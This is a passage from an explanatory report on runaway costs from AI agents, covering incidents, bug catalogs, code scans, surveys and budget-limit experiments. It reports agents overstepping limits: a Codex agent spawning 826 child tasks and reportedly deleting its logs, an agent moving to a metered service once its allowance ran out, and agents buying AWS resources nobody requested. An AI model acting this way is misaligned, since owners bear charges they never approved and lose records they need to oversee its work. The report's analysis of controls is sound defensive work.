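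Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, points out that the only sources for the story are Lan Tian's account and the operator's own statements. The operator also asked for donations in cryptocurrency, and so had a reason to exaggerate, and one participant had suspected a scam from the first message. But someone inventing a loss to attract donations would have had little reason to announce later that AWS had forgiven over two-thirds of it. We also don't know whether the operator had set up any alerts, so we can't conclude from this case that alerts failed.

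### One prompt and 826 child tasks

A case from July 2026 involves a much larger sum but much weaker evidence. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports that a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to check the user interface of one part of a product. The user had selected GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning, but Codex switched to GPT-5.6 Sol in "Ultra" mode and created 826 child tasks without asking for confirmation. The interface check grew into work on servers, login systems, usage metering, security, audits and release preparation.

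Cross calls the $78,000 an estimate and mentions no invoice, payment or refund, so it is unclear whether OpenAI ever charged that amount, or whether the user or OpenAI bore the cost. Codex can also run on a subscription, where tokens count against an allowance and the user doesn't owe the list price. The records are incomplete because the agent reportedly deleted most of its logs. About 2,550 threads remained on the user's computer, but they contained only metadata.

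We can compare the estimate with the only token count Cross gives, about 147.9 billion tokens for a group of 104 child tasks. That is nearly ten times what the developer in Peng and colleagues' study used in 28 days. Willison quotes OpenAI's price for GPT-5.6 Sol as $5 per million input tokens, with a 90% discount for tokens read from the cache. If every token had come from the cache, this group alone would have cost about $74,000, leaving only $4,000 of the estimate for the other 722 tasks.

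Even a small share of uncached tokens would push the cost of the 104 tasks above the $78,000 estimate for the whole run. In the forum post *GPT-5.6*, another Codex user withdrew a claim about 9.31 billion "billed tokens" after finding that 97.9% of them were cached. If the same share of tokens was cached here, the 104 tasks would have cost about $88,000 before any output. Either the whole run was worth more than $78,000 at list prices, or the counters on the user's computer overstate what the agent used. For the recorded tokens, the estimate is right only to an order of magnitude.

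It also matters how much freedom the user had given Codex. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that before version 0.142, Codex started sub-agents only when the user asked for them. This user had a test build of version 0.144. *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a "proactive" mode in which Codex doesn't wait to be asked, and attributes to that mode an explosion in token use documented in a bug report. Cross doesn't say whether the user had switched on proactive mode. If they had, the agent had permission to delegate, but that permission hardly covered doing so 826 times.

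OpenAI tells developers that GPT-5.6 has "a strong sense of the appropriate number of subagents" and that instructions can steer it further. If Cross's account is right, the model can still get that number badly wrong.

Delegation can also make each step more expensive. A participant in the forum thread *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context* found that Codex sub-agents inherit their parent agent's conversation history by default, and had counted about 120 sub-agents in one thread. If an agent with a history of 400,000 tokens started 826 sub-agents and each took 100 steps, rereading the inherited history would cost $20 per sub-agent at the cached price, or about $16,500 in total, excluding any new work.

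The switch to Ultra mode, which splits a task among sub-agents that work at the same time, would also have raised the burn rate. *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that early users found it could exhaust a five-hour allowance in twenty minutes.

### Purchases that nobody requested

A user reports in the forum post *My codex session hit its subscription limit* that a Codex agent used up its subscription allowance in July 2026 and then continued the job on a separately metered service, which cost about $453 in one day.

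Another agent bought something without having such an obstacle to get around. Smith (2026), in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*, reports that Christian Posta, a senior executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested, and he wasn't sure what else it had changed.

The Codex agent was doing the work its user wanted, and Posta's agent had finished its task. Neither case looks like a loop, so a detector that searches for repeated calls would probably have missed both.

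### What a self-triggering function can't do

A function that triggers itself can only do what its developer wrote. These agents made four kinds of decision that a developer normally makes:

| What the agent changed | Example | What a self-triggering function does | Limit that becomes unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The size of the resource | Five 48-processor machines instead of a small server | Uses the memory the developer set | Number of machines |
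| The task | An interface check that grew into server and release work | Repeats the same job | Steps per task |
| The number of workers | 826 child tasks | Starts more copies that do the same job | Spending per agent |
| The payment route | A metered service after the subscription ran out | Waits, retries or fails | Spending on the first service |

People made similar decisions in some of the cloud cases. Milkie Way's founder, for example, changed services to avoid a time limit. The Codex agent that moved to a metered service also got around a limit, but it did so without involving a person.

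This persistence is often useful. A participant in the thread about the $453 bill noted that coding agents routinely try a different connection when one is blocked, which saves their users trouble. The user agreed but replied that those alternatives are free. An agent may be following the same habit when it works around a spending limit as when it works around a technical fault, and the only difference is whether its owner wants it to.

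Agents' choices also affect costs in normal use, though by much less. Dolezal (2026), in *How 20 Vercel AI SDK tickets drove the agent cost gap*, gave the same 49 programming jobs to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The estimated cost was $44.00 for Claude Code and $27.29 for Codex. Each agent chose its own route through the code and how much of its work to check. The whole difference came from the jobs with the widest scope, and Codex cost slightly more on the others.

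The agents used different models with different prices, so their choices explain only part of the gap. Dolezal's employer also sells tools for coding agents. Still, a broad job plausibly leaves an agent more room to spend. A ratio of 1.6 is easy to budget for, whereas the DN42 agent's choice of machines raised the daily cost more than 1,500-fold.

### Why a limit on one meter doesn't limit the total

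Suppose an owner gives an agent a $50 limit for model calls and a key to an AWS account. The agent may need only a few cents' worth of calls to rent a hundred machines, and the AWS bill then keeps growing while the agent stays within its limit. Logan Kelly makes this point about the DN42 case, where a tool that metered model calls would never have detected the machines.

A limit on quantity has a similar weakness if the agent can choose what to buy. A quota of five machines would allow the agent to rent five small servers for $25 a month or the five it chose for about $7,800. A quota works well for the thumbnail function because every copy costs the same.

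Limits on individual agents don't effectively cap total spending either. If each agent can spend $10 and one agent can start others, the maximum is $10 times a number that the agent chooses. With 827 agents, including the original, the maximum is $8,270. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI*, raises the same objection to the older Codex setting, which applied to a single model call. Codex has since added a budget shared by all the agents in a session. A shared budget must also prevent agents running at the same time from each spending the same remaining dollar.

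In the $453 case, the subscription allowance and the metered service had separate limits, so using up the allowance didn't stop spending on the service. The user's organisation had set a $600 monthly limit on the service, but the July bill came to $812.47.

Milkie Way's unlimited database reads show that this problem existed before agents, but the founder could have found the database by reading his own code. An agent's owner has to consider every paid service that the agent's credentials can reach, including those unrelated to the task.

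Total spending is capped only if each of those services has an effective limit. The owner can set a shared budget for all of them or remove the agent's access to the ones it doesn't need.

### The case for calling it an access-control failure

InfoQ argues that restricting the agent's access, an old remedy, would have been enough. The DN42 operator had given the agent full access to AWS. AWS customers can set a permission policy that blocks an account's requests to rent expensive types of machine. The block is immediate and doesn't depend on billing data. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, says that an agent that can launch only small machines "caps its own damage".

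InfoQ compares DN42 with a theft from a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole the agency's access keys and used them to call Claude models, which led to a $14,000 charge for a single day. The agency's own application needed only a small, cheap model, but the keys gave access to all of them, so the attackers could spend far more than the agency intended without any agent making a bad decision.

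The DN42 operator seems to have drawn a similar lesson, at least briefly. They promised to restart the agent with a restricted AWS key and scanning capped at 100 megabits per second, a two-hundredth of the rate the agent had planned. But they also blamed the agent's judgement, concluding that "next time a better agent is needed".

Participants in the thread about the $453 bill disagreed in much the same way. One called it a user error, because the user had left something valuable within the agent's reach. Another called it a "governance gap", in which the ability to use a paid service had become permission to spend money on it. The user accepted responsibility for the setup but wanted agents to ask before they start using a paid service. In the user's experience, Claude Code had always asked first, and the user had assumed Codex would too.

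These views are compatible, because either narrower credentials or an agent that asked first would have prevented the charge. But the owner can enforce narrower credentials, while the agent's behavior may vary with the product, the model or the wording of the task.

Delegating work to sub-agents doesn't necessarily weaken permissions. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that Codex sub-agents inherit the restrictions of the agent that starts them, and that an action needing new approval fails if there is no way to ask the user. Whether strict or loose, the permissions set at the start would therefore have applied to all 826 sub-agents.

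Permission policies help less when the agent overuses something it needs. The DN42 agent could have done its job without large machines, and Posta's agent didn't need new AWS services to repair his computer, but a coding agent can't work without calling a model. The owner of the 826 tasks could have blocked the more expensive model and forbidden delegation, yet a single agent on the permitted model could still have widened the task and kept working. Logan Kelly notes that AWS's permission policies and quotas don't account for how much the current run has already spent.

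The thumbnail function also had permission for everything it did, but choosing permissions in advance seems harder for an agent. A developer can read a thumbnail program and see that it needs two storage buckets and one gigabyte of memory. An agent may find a useful way to do a task that its owner hadn't thought of, so owners have a reason to grant broad access, but that access also lets the agent make purchases they didn't expect.

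The DN42 and $453 cases, like Posta's, therefore fit the access-control explanation well, because their owners could have blocked the purchases without preventing the work. The 826-task case is the most likely to be a failure that ordinary permissions wouldn't have contained, but it is also the least well documented. If the user had switched on proactive delegation, a permission would explain much of that case too.

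## How common the problem is: incident catalogs, code scans and company surveys

Nobody seems to have published the share of agent runs that turn into runaways, or the share of customers who have had to pay for one. The existing counts cover complaints about agent software, risky loops in its code, and companies' survey answers about their AI bills.

### A catalog of complaints

Khan's June 2026 catalog has 110 entries from the public issue trackers of agent software, where users report faults and ask for features. He started with GitHub projects that had at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, and kept those that offered a budget or token setting or had an issue whose title mentioned runaway costs. He then searched the trackers of the remaining 21 projects for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". A report qualified if it stated a loss or a jump in token use,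 explained how the fault arose, or showed the project's maintainers admitting the problem.

Khan counts 63 of the entries as confirmed overruns, meaning that a user described a cost problem with reproducible symptoms, though not necessarily with a bill. The other 47 are supporting evidence. In 28 of them, maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. Another 14 are requests for such a control, and five are borderline.

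A second person labelled the reports without seeing Khan's labels, and the two agreed on 101 of 113. They would have agreed on about 35% by chance alone, so Khan reports Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it is 0.837, which is high.

However, the two raters sorted reports into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests, not into the groups that give the figure of 63. Of the 110 entries, 82 count as bugs, and Khan notes that the 63 can't be recovered by filtering his data file. The high agreement therefore shows that the reports are fairly easy to classify, but doesn't directly confirm the headline number.

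The dates are also hard to reconcile. Khan says searches in summer and autumn 2025 produced all but a few of the entries, yet 15 of them date from 2026. The yearly count rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but he doesn't treat this as evidence that overruns are becoming more common, because the number of agent projects also grew.

### What went wrong

Khan sorted the entries into eight groups by mechanism:

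| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 | The software keeps repeating a step that failed |
| Poor cost visibility | 22 | 9 | The owner can't see the spending, or sees a wrong figure |
| Context growth | 13 | 7 | The text sent to the model keeps getting longer |
| Storage growth | 13 | 5 | Stored data builds up |
| No budget feature | 12 | 6 | The framework has no working limit on total spending |
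| Delegation | 11 | 6 | Several sub-agents draw on one budget at the same time |
| Ignored settings | 6 | 3 | The software drops an option that the developer set |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 | A picture takes up far more tokens than expected |

These counts cover all 110 entries, including the feature requests, so some of the 27 retry loops may not be among the 63 confirmed overruns. The raters agreed much less about mechanisms (kappa 0.44). If each rater used the groups about equally often, they chose the same group for only about half of the entries. They agreed reasonably well only on poor cost visibility and on images and other media.

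Many reports fit more than one group. In one, a user wanted to turn off retries after a timeout, but the software ignored the setting, so the report describes both a retry loop and an ignored setting. Khan calls the groups exploratory. In one passage he says he doesn't report any agreement on them, but he does report some.

At least 34 of the entries concern a missing control more than a process that spends money. Poor cost visibility delays the warning, and a missing budget feature leaves spending uncapped, but neither creates charges by itself. These entries support the idea that runaway spending requires several conditions at once, but they don't show all of them occurring together in any one case.

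Some of the incidents with the most striking token counts may also have cost little. In one report, an image took up 254,201 tokens, about 31 times the model's input limit. The request probably failed, so the user may not have paid for it. In another, a part of the Mastra framework that tracks an agent's work sent up to two million tokens in one call. At the example price of $3 per million, that would cost $6, which is serious only if it happens repeatedly.

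An entry can also stand for many users. Two entries concern a fault in Claude Code that made it repeatedly compact its conversation history. In one, a user spent $235 on this in four days. The discussion in the other refers to at least ten more reports of the same fault, which Khan doesn't count separately.

### Fixes that came after the bill

Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. But the catalog, like customers' accounts of their cloud bills, leaves out overruns that a limit prevented.

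It does show that maintainers can act quickly once they know about a fault. Anthropic fixed one of the Claude Code faults in two days, and the maintainers of Aider, another coding agent, fixed one on the day a user reported it. But Khan's typical repair time covers only faults that someone repaired. Of the 82 bugs, 55 were unfixed when he labelled them, including one in the smolagents framework that had been open for over 13 months.

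Sometimes maintainers have a reason not to add a limit. A smolagents maintainer said the team decided against shortening the agent's record of earlier steps because this "would introduce silent errors". An agent that forgets part of its task may produce a wrong answer that nobody notices, whereas people eventually notice a high bill.

### A comparison group

Khan's keywords were bound to turn up complaints about cost. To check how much they had shaped the results, he also took 20 projects from GitHub's most-starred results for "LLM agent". He collected 3,461 issues, read 186 of them, and found 63 that qualified, from 12 of the 20 projects. The catalog also has 63 confirmed overruns, but the match is a coincidence.

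This suggests that cost problems aren't limited to the projects in the catalog, but it doesn't mean that 60% of agent projects have runaways. Qualifying reports include feature requests, such as three for a "Budget Manager" in SuperAGI. A popular project with hundreds of reports is also likely to have at least one about cost. The 63 make up 1.8% of all the issues Khan collected, though he may have missed some in those he didn't read.

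He did all the labelling for this group himself and had read the full discussion for only about 25 of the 63 reports. Even if his labels are correct, the sample is only 20 projects, so his result is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%.

### Searching code for loops without a limit

Hou and colleagues looked for the fault in source code rather than in complaints. In July 2026 they described a program that reads a project's code without running it, and they applied it to 6,549 Python projects from GitHub. Each project had at least one star and was built on one of eight agent frameworks. They excluded tutorials and the frameworks themselves.

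A simple search for the word "while" would miss many agent loops. A developer may tell a framework that the search step follows the model step and that the model step follows the search step. The program will then loop, although the developer never wrote a loop. The scanner therefore works in stages:

1. It lists the points where each program decides whether to continue, along with its paid calls, growing data, exits and limits.
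2. It connects these into a graph, including links that exist only because of how the framework behaves.
3. It finds cycles in the graph, meaning paths that lead back to where they started, and keeps those that can repeat a paid call or add to stored data.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.

In the last and most important check, the scanner accepts a limit only if it applies to whatever controls the repetition or to a part of the program that contains the whole cycle. A limit of ten turns inside an agent doesn't count if another program scores the agent's answers and restarts it when the score is too low. An exit that depends on what the model writes doesn't count either.

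This process found 340 possible cases in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the relevant code and rejected all but 74. Two of the researchers checked those by hand and confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects. In the other six cases, the program had an effective limit that the scanner couldn't recognise.

The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was a retry with no limit on attempts. In another 16 cases, an agent could keep calling tools as long as the model kept requesting them, and in 14, agents could converse with each other with no limit on turns. One of the retry loops was in LiteRAG, a program that requests a plan from a model and tries again whenever it can't read the answer. It hides the error, so a developer watching for errors might see only a program that is taking a long time.

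### One loop, line by line

Hou and colleagues also found an unbounded loop in a customer-service assistant that the chipmaker NVIDIA publishes as a model for other developers. Simplified, it works like this:

```
1  while True:
2      reply = ask_model(history)
3      if reply has no text and no tool call:
4          history = history + "Respond with a real output."
5      else:
6          return reply
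```

Line 1 starts a loop with no stopping condition of its own. Line 2 sends the conversation to the model, the step that costs money. Line 3 checks whether the reply is empty. If it is, line 4 adds a message to the conversation asking for a proper answer, and the program returns to line 1. If the reply contains text or a tool call, lines 5 and 6 end the loop and pass the reply on.

This is a sensible way to handle an occasional empty reply. As in the agent incidents, it becomes dangerous when the cause persists, for example when a fault at the provider or something in the conversation makes the model return nothing every time. With a 50,000-token history and one call every two seconds, the loop would then cost $270 an hour at the example price, or about $27 with caching.

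Limiting the steps in the surrounding workflow wouldn't help if the whole loop runs inside one step. The developer needs to count the attempts inside the loop, for instance by replacing line 1 with an instruction to try at most three times and then report an error.

### Why 47 in 6,549 is not a rate

The scan found a confirmed loop in about 0.7% of projects. The share of agents that run away could be higher or lower.

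The figure leaves out many ways to waste money. Hou and colleagues deliberately excluded agents that make no progress when the code doesn't show it. The scanner will count an agent with a limit of 200 turns as safe even if the agent uses every turn to rephrase the same search. The scanner also checks whether a limit exists, not how much the permitted work costs, so a loop limited to 25 rounds passes even if every round costs $20. It would also miss an agent like the one on DN42, whose bill depended on the machines it chose.

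The scan also missed seven loops, which the researchers found by comparing its results with those of two other AI-based methods. They made this comparison only in the 264 projects where the scan had already found something suspicious, so nobody knows how many loops it missed in the other 6,285.

Repeat runs also gave different results, because GPT-5.5 didn't always reject the same candidates. The third run recovered only 60 of the 68 confirmed loops and flagged ten other candidates. At most six of those ten were the known false alarms, so the first run must have rejected at least four. If any of the rejected candidates are real loops, the total is higher still.

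However, an unbounded loop may never cause a problem. The researchers didn't run the programs, so the "API cost exhaustion" they list for 65 loops is only a possible impact. NVIDIA's assistant may have handled every empty reply on the second attempt. Some of the projects may have no users, since one GitHub star was enough for inclusion. Companies' private code, which probably handles much of the paid work, isn't in the sample.

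Even a perfect scan would count projects, not runs. One faulty program that a large company runs a million times a day could cause more runaways than a thousand abandoned experiments. To calculate how often runaways happen, researchers would need usage and billing records. The model providers have these records, but Khan says he could not get them.

### What companies report

In *Most businesses say they've been caught out by unexpected high AI bills*, Hale (2026) reports that 82% of businesses surveyed had faced unexpected or unplanned AI bills. Those bills could have come from a runaway agent, a price rise, a popular new tool or a poor forecast. The figure shows that companies find AI costs hard to predict, but it provides little evidence of why.

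*One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey of 107 large organisations by VentureBeat, a technology news site. Of these, 21% relied only on monitoring after the event, such as reading logs, and had no way to stop an agent's spending in real time. The share was similar among companies with over 10,000 employees (18%) and smaller ones (23%).

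The headline may be too optimistic. Another 30% used limits built into their agent platform and 25% had built their own system to intercept agents, but about a quarter named a method that sends work to cheaper models. Using cheaper models lowers the price of each call but doesn't stop a loop. The four answers add up to about 100%, so each company probably chose only one, and some of those using cheaper models may also have had other controls. If none did, nearly half of the sample had no way to stop an agent.

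The sample is also small, so 21% is only about 22 companies. Many of the companies surveyed may not have had much to control yet. Well over a third said that a quarter or less of their supposed agent systems did true multi-step work, and that most were still basic assistants.

Finance chiefs expected their companies to react more slowly. According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that exceeded its approved cost. This doesn't necessarily contradict the VentureBeat survey, because an engineer may be able to stop one agent in seconds, while pausing a whole department's AI use requires approval from several managers. If stopping a runaway agent required the same approval, a three-day delay at GetOnStack's rate of $178 an hour would cost about $12,800.

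Splunk, a part of Cisco that sells monitoring software, ran a much larger survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff in ten countries. *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Splunk concluded companies are rushing to deploy agents and falling behind in monitoring them, while AI costs become more volatile. The conclusion is plausible and fits the other surveys, but it also gives companies a reason to buy Splunk's products.

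These surveys measure surprise, missing controls and slow decisions, but none counts runaways. All three problems could be common even if runaways are rare.

### Large bills from ordinary use

The largest AI bill in the news probably didn't come from a runaway agent either. In May 2026, Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) quoted an AI consultant who said a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit employees' use of Claude. A few days later, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) said the client had spent the money "accidentally". Fortune (2026) then repeated the claim, citing Axios. All three reports rely on the same unnamed consultant's account of an unnamed client.

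Half a billion dollars is hard to believe for any but the very largest companies. *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Microsoft employee who reportedly spent that much in 28 days. At that rate, it would take almost 18,000 people to reach half a billion dollars, and at $1,000 each it would take 500,000. A company could get there with fewer people if some of them had left large numbers of agents running, but the consultant blamed only the missing limits.

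An Amazon team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model to match information about authors with product listings. *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the job cost $1.8 million, went 860% over budget and failed. TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* adds that nobody noticed the overrun for five months. The Financial Times learned about the case from people familiar with an internal Amazon presentation in July 2026, according to *Amazon dépense par erreur 1,8 M$ en utilisant une IA Claude*, an article on the French site Developpez.com.

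If $1.8 million was the total spent, the budget was about $187,500. *Amazon je za preprosto opravilo z umetno inteligenco zapravil 1,8 milijona preveč!*, an article in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, instead treats $1.8 million as the excess, which would make the budget about $209,000. The article also mentions a financial auditing tool that went more than $500,000 over budget and a delivery-planning system that cost an extra $134,000.

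The project may not have involved a loop, even though Constantin's headline uses the word "runaway". If each listing took 5,000 input tokens, $1.8 million would pay for 120 million listings at the example price. A program could spend that much by processing each listing once, and would then stop by itself. The mistake would have been to approve the job without multiplying the price by the number of listings. We can't rule out that the program also repeated some failed calls, but these reports don't mention it.

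The case does resemble a runaway in other ways. No spending cap stopped the job when it reached its budget, and the warning came very late. If the job spent steadily over the five months, it cost about $12,000 a day and used up its budget in about 16 days. A budget alert that someone read would have saved most of the money, even if it had arrived a day late.

Uber's overspending was even less like a runaway. Fortune reports that the company used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, three times as fast as planned. At the time, companies were encouraging their staff to use AI widely. The spending continued only because people kept choosing to use the tools, so a loop detector would not have caught it.

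A cap for each person can control this kind of spending. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) describes a monthly limit at the consulting firm, where some staff had spent up to $1,000 a month. With 10,000 users, such a limit keeps the total to $290,000 a month because the number of users is fixed. If agents can start other agents, their number isn't fixed, so a cap on each agent doesn't limit the total in the same way. Accenture's heaviest users have also lost about 97% of their allowance and are looking for ways to keep access to the tool.

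The distinction is less clear when employees use agents. The Microsoft employee's $28,000 works out to about $42 an hour around the clock, roughly three times the rate of the developer whom Peng and colleagues followed. The employee may have been directing several agents, or some of the spending may have come from an agent that kept working after its results stopped being useful. A company's monthly bill shows the same total in either case.

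### Where the catalog and the scan agree

Retries are the largest group in both Khan's catalog and Hou and colleagues' scan, and make up about a quarter of each:

| Problem | Catalog (110 entries) | Scan (68 loops) |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | 27 (25%) | 17 (25%) |
| Tool calls with no limit | No separate group | 16 (24%) |
| Agents working with other agents | 11 (10%) | 14 conversations (21%) |
| Growing history | 13 (12%) | 19 (28%), also counted under other problems |
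| Poor cost visibility | 22 (20%) | Not part of the scan |

The percentages match partly by luck, given how often Khan's raters disagreed about mechanisms. Khan also searched for words like "infinite loop", and the scanner looked only for loops, so neither could have shown that loops are a minor problem. Still, Khan started from users' complaints and the scanner from code that may never have caused any, and both found many retries without a limit. This is good evidence that developers often make this mistake.

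The losses in the catalog are much smaller than those in the famous cases. The largest is about $2,150, reported by a user of Danswer, an open-source AI search tool. Khan says this loss dominates the catalog's total, so the other reported losses probably add up to less. GetOnStack's claimed loss was about 22 times as large, and the accounting agent's about 23 times. The Claude Code user who spent $235 in four days lost about $2.45 an hour, not much more than the log cleaner cost Pudwell's customer.

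Small losses may be typical and the famous cases rare, or public bug reports may leave out many of the large losses. The people who report bugs in open-source software are often individual developers, who tend to notice a charge of a few hundred dollars on their own card. A company that has lost $50,000 is more likely to ask its provider for a refund than to describe the loss in a public bug report.

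## Experiments with spending limits for agents

Some researchers have run the same task under different spending limits to test how well the limits work, which bug reports can't show. Others have told a model its budget and checked whether it stayed within that budget. The limits they tested run in the agent's own program or in software between the agent and the provider, not at the provider.

### One call under three designs

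Suppose an agent may spend $1 on a task and has spent 50 cents on its first seven calls to a model. The eighth call sends 50,000 tokens, which cost 15 cents at the example price, and the model's answer costs another 1.5 cents. For simplicity, assume that every later call also costs 16.5 cents.

With a step limit of 20, the program checks only that it has made fewer than 20 calls. It makes the eighth call and twelve more, then stops after spending about $2.65. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, list a step limit in all eight agent frameworks they compared.

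With a post-call check, the program adds up the cost after each call and stops once the total reaches $1. After the tenth call the total is 99.5 cents, so the program makes an eleventh and ends at $1.16.

A pre-call check needs a cost estimate that is very unlikely to be too low. Suppose the program doubles the expected input cost, to 30 cents, and adds 6 cents for the longest answer it allows. Before the eighth call, it reserves 36 of the remaining 50 cents. The call costs 16.5 cents, so the program refunds the other 19.5 and has 33.5 cents left. A ninth call would also require reserving 36 cents, so the program refuses it and stops with 66.5 cents spent. Only this design keeps to the budget, but it leaves a third of the money unspent, which would have covered two more calls.

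### A retry loop with a two-cent budget

Khan rebuilt a retry loop from a bug report about the LangGraph framework and ran it under six limits. Three were step limits in the LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen frameworks, set to 20, five and four steps. Two were checks that ran after each call, one inside the agent program and one in LiteLLM, a program that passes calls on to model providers. The sixth was his own design, written in the programming language Rust, which ran its check before each call.

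The main test ran each setup 30 times on Claude Sonnet 4 with a two-cent budget. The setups with step limits or post-call checks went over budget in every run, and the pre-call design never did.

These 30 runs are weaker evidence than 30 independent runs would be, because Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's answers and the runs were nearly identical. He says the cautious reading is to count each set of 30 as one observation. He puts more weight on 160 runs of his design at four levels of randomness, in which the design never exceeded the budget or wrongly refused a call.

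He also ran the loop with a budget of 0.54 cents on three cheaper models, ten times for each combination. The table shows average total spending as a percentage of that budget, so 1,395% means about 14 times the budget, or 7.5 cents.

| Limit | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | No completed runs |
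| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Post-call check in the program | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| Post-call check in LiteLLM | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Pre-call check, rough estimate | 70% | 168% | 153% |
| Pre-call check, cautious estimate | 12% | 0% | 34% |

Under AutoGen's four-turn limit, Claude Haiku cost 28 times as much as GPT-4o mini. Khan used common settings for the step limits and didn't try to match them to the budget, so a careful developer could have done better. But developers use step limits to control costs, and a limit that works with one model can fail badly when they switch to another.

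CrewAI completed no runs with Llama because the model kept producing malformed tool calls. CrewAI's internal retries ran out before its step limit could take effect.

As expected, the post-call checks let one excess call through. Because the budget was so small, that call could push spending to 68% over the limit. On a $50 budget, one excess call at 16.5 cents would be an overrun of 0.3%. So a post-call check is probably good enough for a single agent that makes cheap calls.

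On Claude Haiku, spending was exactly the same with a pre-call check based on a rough estimate as with the post-call checks. Checking in advance doesn't help if the estimate is too low. A pre-call check with a cautious estimate kept spending within budget on all three models, but on Claude Haiku it did so by refusing the first call.

The design may also have blocked every call in the main test, which used Sonnet 4 with a two-cent budget. In another test of this loop, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Khan puts the estimated cost of one call at over three cents, about six times the 0.54-cent budget. A similar estimate on Sonnet 4 would have exceeded the two-cent budget too. On Claude Haiku with two cents, the design let one call through and blocked the second.

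A four-line Python counter using the same estimate also stayed within the budget in all 30 runs, so a single agent doesn't need Khan's software to get this result.

### Two sub-agents and one balance

Suppose two sub-agents share a budget of $10. Both read the balance at the same moment, see $10, and start jobs that cost $8 each. Each job fits within the budget, but together they cost $16. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the timing.

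Checks made after each call can also let agents overspend, because the recorded total doesn't include calls still in progress. Every sub-agent running at that point can make one call over the limit, so the 826 child tasks in the Codex case could have made hundreds of extra calls, compared with one for a single agent.

A check before each call keeps sub-agents from overspending a shared budget only if it also reserves the money. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, separates a plain check, which "holds no quota", from a reservation that sets aside the call's maximum cost beforehand. If two sub-agents share $10 and the first reserves $8, the second has only $2 available and can't start its job. The program also has to check and reserve in one indivisible step, usually by using a lock that makes one sub-agent wait while another updates the balance. Alternatively,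 it can divide the money beforehand so that each sub-agent has its own share to spend.

Khan tested these options with three sub-agents on Claude Haiku. Each made one call that cost 0.023 cents, and the program estimated 0.031 cents per call:

| Design | Budget | Sub-agents that ran | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 0.06 cents | 3 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance, with lock and reservation | 0.06 cents | 1 | 0 of 30 |
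| Separate shares | 0.06 cents | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares | 0.10 cents | 3 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, the three sub-agents spent 0.069 cents, 15% over budget. When Khan raised the budget to 0.069 cents or more, the same faulty program stayed within it. A developer who tests with a large budget could therefore miss the fault until more sub-agents run at once.

A shared balance with a lock, written in Rust, also stayed within budget in all 30 runs, but developers have to remember to use the lock. Khan's own design avoids this by giving each budget a single owner. If a developer tries to give the same budget to two sub-agents, the program won't compile. Few developers can use this design at present, since none of the frameworks in his catalog of incidents is written in Rust.

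### The cost of a cautious estimate

Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times what a call costs. It uses the number of bytes in the request as an upper limit on the number of tokens, because every token contains at least one byte, but most contain several. For Claude models it doubles the result, since Anthropic may add text such as tool descriptions after the program sends the request. It also allows for the longest permitted answer, though most answers are shorter.

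Reserving more than a task costs doesn't waste much money, because the unused part is refunded. In a trial with Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, Khan gave an agent 40 small tasks and a budget of five cents. The agent completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the program enforcing the budget refused the rest. A task cost about 0.18 cents on average, but the program reserved 5.64 times the actual cost, so it needed about 1.04 cents to start another. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for five more tasks at the average cost.

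A single agent always stops with less than the estimated cost of one call left in its budget. With a $50 budget and estimates of 36 cents per call, it would leave less than 1% unspent. Reserving too much is a bigger problem when many agents work at once, because each holds a reservation during its call. A hundred agents would tie up $36 of the $50 for calls that cost $16.50 in total.

A version that learns from earlier calls gives better estimates, typically reserving 2.11 times the actual cost. Asking the provider for an exact token count reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.1 times, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call, or three to six minutes over 200 calls.

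### When the estimate fails

Reasoning models produce hidden tokens that make the estimate unreliable. Khan says these can amount to 5–50 times the visible text. This is a serious gap, because coding agents often use reasoning models. He recommends using the provider's own limit on reasoning as the main control, with his design as a second layer. At $15 per million tokens, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds 1.5 cents to each estimate.

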